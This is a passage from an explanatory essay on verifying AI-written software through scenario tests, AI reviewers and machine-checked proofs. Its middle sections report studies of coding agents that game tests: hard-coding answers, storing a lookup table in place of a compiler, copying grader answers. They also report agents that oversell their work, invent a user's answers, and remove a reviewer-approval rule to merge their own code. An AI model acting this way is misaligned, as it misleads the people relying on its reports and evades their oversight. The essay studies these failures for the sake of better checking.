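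The approach suits data analysis because users can see the results on the screen and judge them. It is harder to apply to a program that may run for months before a late parcel reveals a fault. Plainbook also can't keep track of changes outside the notebook. If a user runs the step "add to the database a student with a major in Biology" twice, the database ends up with two new students. The shop's program often makes changes of this kind, to orders, stock and payments.

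## Tests and AI reviewers in place of human readers

To check a program like the shop's without reading it, someone has to run it, preferably on made-up orders and payments, and needs a way to tell whether it did the right thing, which programmers call a test oracle. For the refund rule, the oracle was an expected result that a person had written down. An AI model that watches the program run can also serve as an oracle, and a team can have other AI models read the code.

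### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM forbids human review of its agents' code and relies on running the program instead. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes how he and two colleagues began in July 2025 to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. They didn't get far until they gave the agents tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. For example, a program that always returns "true" passes a test that only expects "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code.

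By February 2026, the team worked roughly like this:

1. People write a specification of what the software should do. StrongDM published its own coding agent, Attractor, as three documents of detailed specification and no code, for users to hand to an agent of their choice.
2. The team assembles scenarios, each of which describes something a user does from start to finish. It often stores them outside the code base, so that the coding agents can't tailor the program to them.
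3. Agents build working copies of the outside services that the software depends on, such as Slack for messages and Okta for logins.
4. Simulated users go through the scenarios with the program and these copies, thousands of times an hour.
5. An AI model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user.
6. The coding agents revise the program until the results are good enough, and nobody reviews the code.

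A scenario for the shop might follow a customer who orders a coat, receives it late and requests a refund. The program would use a simulation of the payment company's service, so no real money would move. This scenario would expose the fault in the refund rule, but only if somebody thought to write it.

Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team made each copy by having an agent build an imitation of a service from its public documentation. Jay Taylor, one of the developers, added that the copies had to work with the popular libraries that outside programmers use to connect to the real services. These libraries gave the team a check on the copies that its own agents had not written.

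### What a satisfaction score establishes

StrongDM calls its measure satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all runs

It uses a fraction because much of its software contains language models, which may behave differently each time.

If the shop's program satisfies the user in all of 1,000 runs, the owner can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 3 of every 1,000 real cases, provided that real customers behave like the simulated ones and the AI judge makes no mistakes. But if every parcel in the scenarios arrives the next day, even a million runs won't test how the program handles slow parcels. The judge may also wrongly accept a rule of 30 days from the order. And if the copy of the payment company's system contains the same misunderstanding as the program, the error won't show up until the program connects to the real system.

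A score of 99% does not show how serious the failures in the other 1% were, because it counts them all equally. In StrongDM's field, managing people's permissions across connected services, a failure might mean that a page loaded slowly or that a former employee could still open the payroll files.

Some properties of code don't show up in its behavior. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The code often worked but could not be used as it was, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. Those agents are long out of date, but a satisfaction score would still miss such problems.

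Willison was surprised that StrongDM had chosen security software, where he would least have expected unreviewed AI code. He was impressed by the hidden scenarios, which he compared to an outside team of aggressive human testers, an expensive but very effective way to ensure quality. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use. Willison put this at $20,000 a month and found the method much less interesting at that price, because only a company with very profitable products could afford it. McCarthy gives no figures for how many faults reach customers, so it is hard to say what StrongDM gets for the money.

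### Passing the tests without doing the job

Even when agents can't read the tests, they may build whatever the tests measure instead of what the person asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table for web pages in a different programming framework, as a library that other programs could reuse. The 222 tests involved clicking on a page, so they ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests at any time but saw only their names and whether they passed.

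Eleven of those 12 runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of them, the agent had put some or all of the table's main functions, such as sorting and selecting rows, directly into the demo page, and the library's own versions were missing or unused. In one such run, Ma and colleagues replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. Another agent reported that it had finished, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

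In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the tests. Access to the tests therefore made the visible behavior much better and the rest of the work worse. Eighteen runs on one task can't show how common this is, but the same thing could happen to a shop owner who asks for a refund rule that her website and phone app can share, and then tests only the website.

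Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem on 30 larger tasks, from a 1,500-line program that reads a data format to an operating system kernel of 110,000 lines. The agents received a specification and visible tests, each of which covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the features in ways that the specification already required. For each program, the researchers calculated

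gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so those results were little help in identifying which programs worked. The gap tended to grow with task size, though the relationship was loose. The gap's 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

The most blatant case involved a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

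Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, the usual term for earning a good score by exploiting the measure of success. The term seems too harsh when an agent tries a hard task and fails, but someone who sees only the visible results can't tell that kind of failure from a deliberate trick.

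Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably reduce the gap, and better visible tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points. They also examined a C compiler that Claude had written under constant human supervision. It passed a large, well-known set of tests and handled valid programs well. But it accepted many invalid programs, such as one that gave three numbers to a function that takes two, because the tests contained only valid programs.

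Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured deliberate shortcuts more directly. He gave 13 models office-like tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered some opportunities to cheat. One model, for instance, found a file with the grader's answers and copied them. Rates of cheating ranged from 0% to 13.9% across the models. When Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly but left the opportunities to cheat unchanged, the rate rose for all 13 models. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks now cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases. Either of these increases could be chance, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be.

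Newer models still have this problem. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

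### Overselling in real coding sessions

Agents may behave differently on test tasks than in real work. The AI research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The idea came from Ryan Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he had described agents that exaggerated their success. He warned that his own experience was probably worse than most people's, because he often gives agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

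Transluce looked for overselling and monitor evasion in sessions with coding agents. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe that its work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session record supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on its own work without permission. More than half of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff.

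| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The 34.7% includes many small exaggerations. One agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. A single claim like this was enough to count toward the figure, even if the agent corrected it later. "Severe" meant that the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent tried to ask the user sixteen questions, got only empty replies because of a technical fault, and invented an answer to each. It then saved the answers as the user's decisions for other agents to follow. In another, an agent removed a rule that required a reviewer's approval, merged its own code, and put the rule back.

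An AI model, Claude Opus 5, gave the verdicts. A second model challenged every verdict of "severe", and researchers checked some of them by hand. Most of the public sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer current, and one user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe evasion. The rate of overselling also differs about sixfold between the two sources. So no single rate describes coding agents in general.

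These rates are much higher than the 1.7% of pull requests in which Gong and colleagues found a clear mismatch between the description and the code, but the two studies measured different things. An agent can describe its change accurately and still falsely claim to have run tests, and comparing the description with the code would not reveal that.

### Why AI reviewers can miss the same faults

A team that doesn't trust the agent's own report can ask another agent to review the code. How much this helps depends on whether the second agent makes different mistakes. For two reviewers, A and B,

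P(both miss a fault) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it, given that A missed it).

Suppose two AI reviewers, A and B, each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults get past both. But if B misses 90% of the faults that A misses, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% get past both, and the second review has hardly helped. The same applies to an author and a reviewer. If both are copies of one model, they had the same training, so the reviewer may not notice a wrong assumption that the author made.

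Zietsman (2026) argues that such a review is also circular if there is no specification, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. A model from a different company may have different blind spots, but it still has no record of what the shop owner wanted, so it would have no reason to flag her refund rule.

Several studies that Zietsman summarises support the idea that AI models share mistakes. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that when models vote on which program is right, they tend to agree on the same plausible wrong answer. In another study, the errors of AI-written test programs were more clustered than people's errors. A written specification doesn't fully solve the problem. Jin and Chen found that models often rejected correct code when they compared it with requirements in ordinary language, and that more elaborate prompts made this worse.

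Zietsman also ran three small experiments, each with five short Python functions, and planted one bug in each function. AI reviewers examined every function five times without a specification.

The first experiment used five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. The second used code that broke the conventions of a particular trade. At first, comments in the code stated the right convention, so Claude could compare the code with the comments. After Zietsman replaced these comments with neutral ones, Claude still found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four of five attempts. It never found the fifth, a method of estimating interest rates that looks reasonable to a programmer but departs from the bond market's convention.

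The third experiment used four reviewers. The table shows how many of its five attempts each reviewer got right.

| What the code got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
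| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the medical rule, a code for an external cause, such as a fall, cannot be a patient's main diagnosis. All four models missed the error in every run. The reserve fuel code had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed this bug and confidently stated that the swapped figures were the official rule.

In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and bug, the reviewer found the bug either every time or never, so running the same reviewer again would have added almost nothing. Adding Gemini to the other three models, however, would have caught the fuel error. Using different models can therefore help if at least one of them can check the code against the relevant rule, but no model can do that for a rule the owner has never stated.

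The three experiments used tiny samples and planted bugs. The scenarios Zietsman wrote in advance caught every bug, but he wrote them to target those bugs, so this result shows only that a check works if the person writing it already knows what to look for. Two of the four reviewers used models from Anthropic. The experiments mostly show that reviewers can't apply conventions they don't know. Because the bugs were planted, they don't measure whether a model overlooks the mistakes it would make itself.

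### A healthcare platform without a human code reader

Ferris and Bonilla's healthcare case combines most of these methods in a working business. The operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written the platform herself. Her agents built a system that helped a healthcare practice with notes, scheduling and payroll, and handled backups and access to records. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

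The operator described each feature she wanted and approved or changed the agent's plan. The agent then wrote the code. After automatic tests, another agent that had not seen the development conversation reviewed it. She could then try the change on a private copy of the platform. Nothing entered production, the version the practice used, without her approval, and the agents had no access to production data. She also had fresh agents carry out wider audits. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question and kept them from seeing each other's answers.

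The agent began each session by rereading a rulebook of lessons from earlier failures. When something broke, she had the agent repair it, search for similar faults and, where appropriate, add a test. She was wary of the tests too: "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she had the failure recreated and made sure the test detected it.

Ferris and Bonilla compared her accumulated checks with four outside security references that she had not used to create them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. This is a good result for someone who couldn't read the code. It doesn't show that the platform was secure, because a check can exist and still be wrong, and one uncovered item may be enough for an attacker. The agents may also have learned about these public references in training.

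Several of her checks were wrong. Some backup monitors checked that certain steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 90 of 100 checks passed and ten returned nothing, the pass rate would be 100%.

The most harmful fault was in a monitor that could act by itself. It mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. If the monitor could only send messages, the same mistake would have wasted only a few minutes of her time.

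She did well where she could see the outcome, for example by trying a page before it went live. The clearest failures concerned things she could learn about only from other software. She had kept the power to decide what entered production, but a false report about the backups prevented her from using it well. Her reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots. The case shows that someone who can't read code can still set limits on what agents may do, but needs evidence about whether the checks work as well as about the program. Because it covers one operator and has no comparison, it can't show whether her methods led to fewer faults than another approach would have.

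### The case against relying on iteration

People who think engineers must keep understanding AI-written code have a more general objection. A team can find a fault, have an agent repair it, and start again, but this loop fixes only the faults that show up in failed tests, poor ratings, complaints or other signals that somebody observes.

Suppose a program has 100 faults, the team's checks can detect 90 of them, and each round of repairs removes half of the detectable faults that remain. After five rounds, about three detectable faults are left, and after ten rounds there are almost none. The ten faults that the checks can't detect are all still there. The test results have improved after every round, and the team may now trust the program more than it should. If repairs sometimes introduce new faults, those that the checks can't detect will accumulate.

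Choosing among versions can make this worse, as it did when the table of stored answers beat the real compiler. A team that always keeps the version that looks best will sometimes keep one whose faults are better hidden. People also tend to investigate disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. In an AI safety experiment, for example, researchers would probably recheck a result if a scoring error made a new training method look useless, but they might miss an error that made the method look good. A company could then rely on that method when it released a dangerous model, and might not learn from the mistake in time.

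Supporters of this argument hold that checking whether real software does what people want takes judgment, because no specification covers every choice an agent has to make while writing it. They therefore want experts to read at least the most important code, though they accept that understanding the code does not guarantee safety.

They also cite the measurements of overselling and test-gaming. The 34.7% figure is weak support because most of those cases were minor. The severe cases matter more, but there were far fewer of them. The SpecBench results are more relevant to iteration, because the agents improved on visible tests while their programs remained unfit for ordinary use.

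But reading also reveals only some faults, so the argument applies to any team that relies on a single kind of check, including reading. Reading does give people a chance to notice a fault before anyone thinks of a test for it. For example, the word "order" in the refund rule might prompt a reader to notice one.

### When failures are good teachers

Defenders of iteration reply that the checks improve too. When Thaman moved the grader's files out of the agents' reach, protected other files and checked each step more strictly, the rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still completed about 83% of tasks. In the SpecBench tests, stronger models had smaller gaps. The healthcare operator turned her failures into new tests, and a fault that no check can detect today may be easy to detect once it has caused a complaint.

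Better models may not cheat less, because people give them harder work, and Thaman found more cheating on harder tasks. He expects simple precautions to become less effective as models learn subtler tricks.

The reply works well for software whose failures appear quickly, do little damage and can be reversed. If an agent breaks the layout of the shop's product page, someone will notice within hours, and the owner can restore yesterday's version. The same is true of many internal tools, prototypes and reports that people look at every day. With software like this, a team may learn more from a few failures than from weeks of reading the code, and spend less.

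Even within one program, some faults are much easier to learn from than others. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, but one who receives $50 too much may say nothing. Similarly, with StrongDM's product, an employee who can't open a file will report it, but one who can open too many has no reason to. Complaints will therefore help correct access that was wrongly denied, but may do little to correct access that was wrongly granted.

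Iteration is least suitable when the first clear sign of a fault is the disaster itself. A backup may look fine for years and then prove unusable when the business needs it. A team can learn about such faults early by deliberately causing the failure under safe conditions. For example, it can restore last night's backup to a spare computer every month, or try to open the payroll files from a former employee's account. Neither test requires reading the code, but someone has to know which failures the business could not survive.

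## Machine-checked proofs of code nobody has read

A test covers one situation, whereas a proof can cover every situation that a specification describes. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a formal specification. The work can be divided like this:

1. A person writes or approves the specification.
2. An AI writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
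3. A small program called a proof checker goes through the proof. Every step has to follow from axioms or earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. If a single step doesn't, the checker rejects the proof.

Checking a proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding it took a great deal, so it doesn't matter whether the AI understood the program or guessed. People don't need to read the program or the proof, as long as they read the specification.

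### A payment program with a proof

Suppose the shop lets customers hold store credit and send it to each other. The owner approves two rules. Here b(x) is the balance of account x before a transfer and b′(x) is the balance after it:

- the total stays constant: Σ b′(x) = Σ b(x);
- nobody goes into debt: if b(x) ≥ 0 for every x, then b′(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

An agent writes this:

```
def transfer(caller, source, target, amount):
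    if amount <= balance[source]:
        balance[source] = balance[source] - amount
        balance[target] = balance[target] + amount
```

The agent can't prove the rule about debt. If someone "sends" minus $50, the condition holds, and the target account loses $50 that it may not have. So the agent changes the condition to `0 <= amount <= balance[source]`, which also stops customers from stealing money this way.

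The proof covers every pair of accounts and every amount. If the condition fails, no balance changes. If it holds, the source loses exactly what the target gains, so the total stays the same. The source ends with b(source) − amount, which is at least zero, and the target's balance doesn't fall. If the source and the target are the same account, its balance doesn't change.

Ana has $100 and Ben has $20. Ben calls the program to transfer $100 from Ana's account to his own. Ana now has nothing and Ben has $120. The total is still $120 and nobody is in debt, so both rules hold. The program receives the caller's name but never uses it, because neither rule restricts who may order a transfer.

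The owner could add a rule that only an account's owner can reduce its balance: if b′(x) < b(x), then the caller owns x. The agent would then have to add a check on the caller to the code before it could finish a proof. But this rule would prevent the shop from taking back credit it had issued by mistake. A program that never moves any money would satisfy all three rules, so the owner also has to think of a rule that requires valid transfers to go through.

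### What people still have to trust

The trusted base consists of the parts of a system that must be right for its guarantees to hold and that nothing else checks. For the payment program it includes:

- the specification, which at first allowed Ben to take Ana's money;
- the proof checker, which might accept a faulty proof;
- the compiler, because the proof is about source code and the processor runs machine code (a verified compiler such as CompCert reduces this risk);
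- the hardware, since a memory fault could change a balance;
- assumptions about the surroundings, for example that transfers happen one at a time. If Ana sends $100 from two phones at once, both requests might see her $100 before either deducts it.

Sometimes the proof is about a model of the code rather than the code itself. With *Formal*, a tool for coding agents, the agent writes a mathematical model of a function, chooses the properties the function should have, and writes the proofs. In the tool's example, the proof covers the model for all whole numbers, but the tool compares the model with the Python code only through an ordinary test on five pairs of numbers.

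### False proofs that checkers accepted

Lean is a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs. Its proof checker, the kernel, is small so that people have less code to trust. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

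The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Three days after Kumar published, someone reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug would have "proved" that Ben can't take Ana's money. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within about an hour of the report.

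A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof, because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, doubts that independent checkers help much. Paulson knew of no case where one had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

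Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) made Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof by using a bug in how it cuts up text.

According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers responded by having Claude write a checker, con-leche, and prove that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The compiler that builds con-leche could still introduce errors, so the developers used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler error would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the assurance partly circular, but an accidental bug in that kernel would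 matter only if the proof happened to depend on it.

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on con-leche, reports not yet having seen an agent attack a proof checker unless someone had asked it to. This may be surprising, since the agents described earlier sometimes changed their tests to get a pass.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians use the zeta function, ζ, to study prime numbers. The hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The proof had about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping.

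The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
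3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it.

A person needed to read only the statement being proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement 16 months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two files contain everything the release claims to prove, and the other 175,185 files only support it.

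The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code that could run and interfere with them. This mattered because Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled the original with Lean 4.33.1, which still had Ilunga's bug. He also ran nanoda on the export, and it finished in under 28 minutes.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a 76,000-line version of the proof, less than a hundredth the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the original ones and that six checkers accepted it. People who had read the original statements therefore had nothing new to read. Likewise, if an agent rewrote the whole payment program overnight and the rules and other assumptions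 stayed the same, the owner would only need to know that a checker had accepted the new proof.

Independent checking may take so much computing power, though, that the checker needs help from the company whose work is being checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the work could continue only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

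### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on proofs without readers

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody would gain confidence from proofs like these. They described a mathematical proof as a message to other mathematicians, who hear it, referee it, and restate, generalize and use the result. They argued that this process makes a theorem believable and exposes most of the errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, about colouring maps, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

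Proofs about programs don't get this treatment because they are long and dull. De Millo and colleagues wrote of such a proof that "nobody is ever going to read it", so people could accept it only on blind faith. They imagined a programmer who gives a machine a 300-line program and comes back to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought this would never happen with real software, and that even a small change to a program could mean starting the proof again.

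The computer scientist Leslie Lamport responded that year with a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note about the letter, he wrote that they had made some excellent observations but had set up a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters.

The objection about tedium no longer holds, because AI can write a long proof and write another after each change. The Riemann case also shows that experts can be fully confident in a proof that nobody has read from beginning to end. They still relied on a social process to vet the statement and the checkers. Number theorists reviewed a definition, programmers wrote competing checkers, and volunteers compared results. The owner can use the same checkers for the payment program, but perhaps only one person will read its specification.

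People also became confident in the proof before they understood it. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses but didn't fully prove any of them. Some mathematicians worry about moving on too quickly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages but expect lasting damage if people do it badly. For software, a valid proof doesn't give anyone the knowledge that Naur thought people needed to change a program sensibly.

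De Millo and colleagues also objected that a proof that a program fits its specification is valuable only if the two have independent origins. This objection matters more now that AI writes the proofs. An agent that can't complete a proof can repair the program or weaken the specification. If it replaced "the caller owns the account" with "the caller is a customer", the proof would succeed, but Ben could still take Ana's money. The owner can prevent this by keeping the specification where the agent can't edit it, as the volunteers did with the Riemann statement.

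They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people remove safeguards because they believe a system can't fail. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected verified programs to have none. A shop could make the same mistake if it stopped keeping transaction logs after its payment program passed a checker.

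### Smith on specifications as models

De Millo and colleagues pointed out that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one can't itself be formal. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith 1985), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, develops a related objection. It begins with an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960. The station's radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat found an attack implausible, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and did not retaliate.

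Smith distinguished the program, the model and the world. The designers of the warning system had a model of what their radar could detect, and the moon wasn't in it. They would have written a formal specification in terms of the same model, so a proof would not have revealed the omission. A proof relates a program to a specification, and Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

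He gives the example of a program that must take a number C and find numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless to someone who wanted 2 and 7. If the specification also rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

A buyer might specify a refrigerator's temperature, power consumption, price and volume, but she would also expect it not to weigh a ton or throw out its contents when someone opens the door. A supplier's common sense normally covers such points. Today's agents have much more common sense than the programs Smith knew, so they might suggest the missing rule about who can order a transfer. But a shop can't rely on them to know which unusual cases matter to it.

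Smith also thought verification could handle programs of only a few hundred lines, and AI has made much longer proofs possible. But the Riemann proof isn't evidence against his main argument, because he treated mathematics as a special case. Mathematics deals with abstract structures, so the model differs little from what it represents, and unlike software, it has no customers who might use it in unexpected ways.

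### Why requirements are harder to state than theorems

Even mathematicians make mistakes when they write formal statements. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody will find a valid proof.

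Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that Alpöge's additional theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, need a "strictly greater than" sign. With "greater than or equal to", two of the theorems would include genuine zeros where they don't hold.

A statement that claims too much may therefore be noticed, because no proof of it will pass. Xena applies this reasoning to a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and that the best evidence they were right was that an AI system had proved the theorem.

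There is no such warning when a statement is too weak. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof. It also proves that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Neither result means that every translation is hopeless or that the formal proofs are invalid. But people have to compare the written and formal proofs before they treat a check of one as a check of the other.

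Software specifications are especially likely to require too little, because programmers or agents can write a program to fit whatever rules they have. The two rules about balances were easy to satisfy, and nothing in the successful proof showed that a rule was missing. Requirements also change, and many have no simple form. De Millo and colleagues mention that the French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, dates from 1859, and generations of mathematicians have agreed on what it means.

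### Fetzer on programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a more radical objection in *Program verification*. He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but he regarded a program as a causal model of an algorithm, something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. Logic alone can't establish how a physical object will behave, so he concluded that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

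If a memory chip changes Ana's $100 balance to $36, the proof about transfers remains valid, but she has lost $64. No AI can write a proof that removes this gap between what is proved and what the hardware does.

Ten researchers answered in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misrepresented their aims, because verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Paulson agrees, and *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Machine Logic, 2025) argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. Physicists also prove theorems about models of the world, and their predictions are good enough to land people on the moon.

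Fetzer's conclusion is therefore true, but it has limited practical importance because engineers can measure how often chips fail and add hardware that detects errors. Smith's objection is more serious for most programs, since engineers can't measure how often an owner will forget a rule.

Developers of verified systems still test them. The team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, tests its speed, whether it works with other software, and the unverified code that its proofs depend on. They also test verified functions to check that they do what people intended. But Paulson points out that testing software reveals less than test-driving a car, because software can behave like a car that runs beautifully until exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Proofs can rule out such rare failures, as long as the specification covers them.

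### AI-written verified software in 2026

Con-leche is the best example of AI-written verified software in serious use. Breitner began with a different design on 30 July but abandoned it after several weeks because it was too slow. By mid-October Lean was shipping con-leche, which checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

A proof checker is an unusually favourable case, because its main requirement, never to accept a contradiction, is short and exact. This requirement is still incomplete, since a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it. People know that con-leche is useful because they have seen it accept Mathlib. Breitner's expert supervision, which de Moura describes as "heavy", also mattered.

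Results for ordinary software are more modest. Lahiri describes VeriStruct, an AI system that works with Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, such as linked lists and hash maps. Another system, AutoVerus, learned from proofs and specifications that had been automatically filtered for quality. It was 3.6 times as accurate at writing proofs as GPT-4o given no examples. GPT-4o is long out of date, and Lahiri notes that most of this early research used benchmark problems.

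The largest AI-era proofs are in mathematics. De Moura reports that one Lean project, on the Courtade–Kumar theorem, has more than 50 million lines, and that people have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. The present method of exporting proofs to independent checkers doesn't scale to that size. These figures show how much proof text AI can produce, but not that it can verify a shop's software, because even a very short statement can have a long proof.

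Some of the tools can be hidden from users. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, programmers write conditions next to the code, and an automatic prover checks that the code meets them. An agent can turn a request into a Dafny program, revise it until the prover accepts it, and compile it to a common language such as Python. The user would see only the request and the finished program.

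She would not need to learn Dafny, but if the conditions stayed hidden too, nobody would check them against what she wanted. The agent could read "let customers send credit to each other" as the two rules about balances and correctly report that it had verified the program. Astrogator avoids this by having the user confirm the formal rules first. Councilman and colleagues expect even a good formal version to leave out part of what the user wants, because her description left it out.

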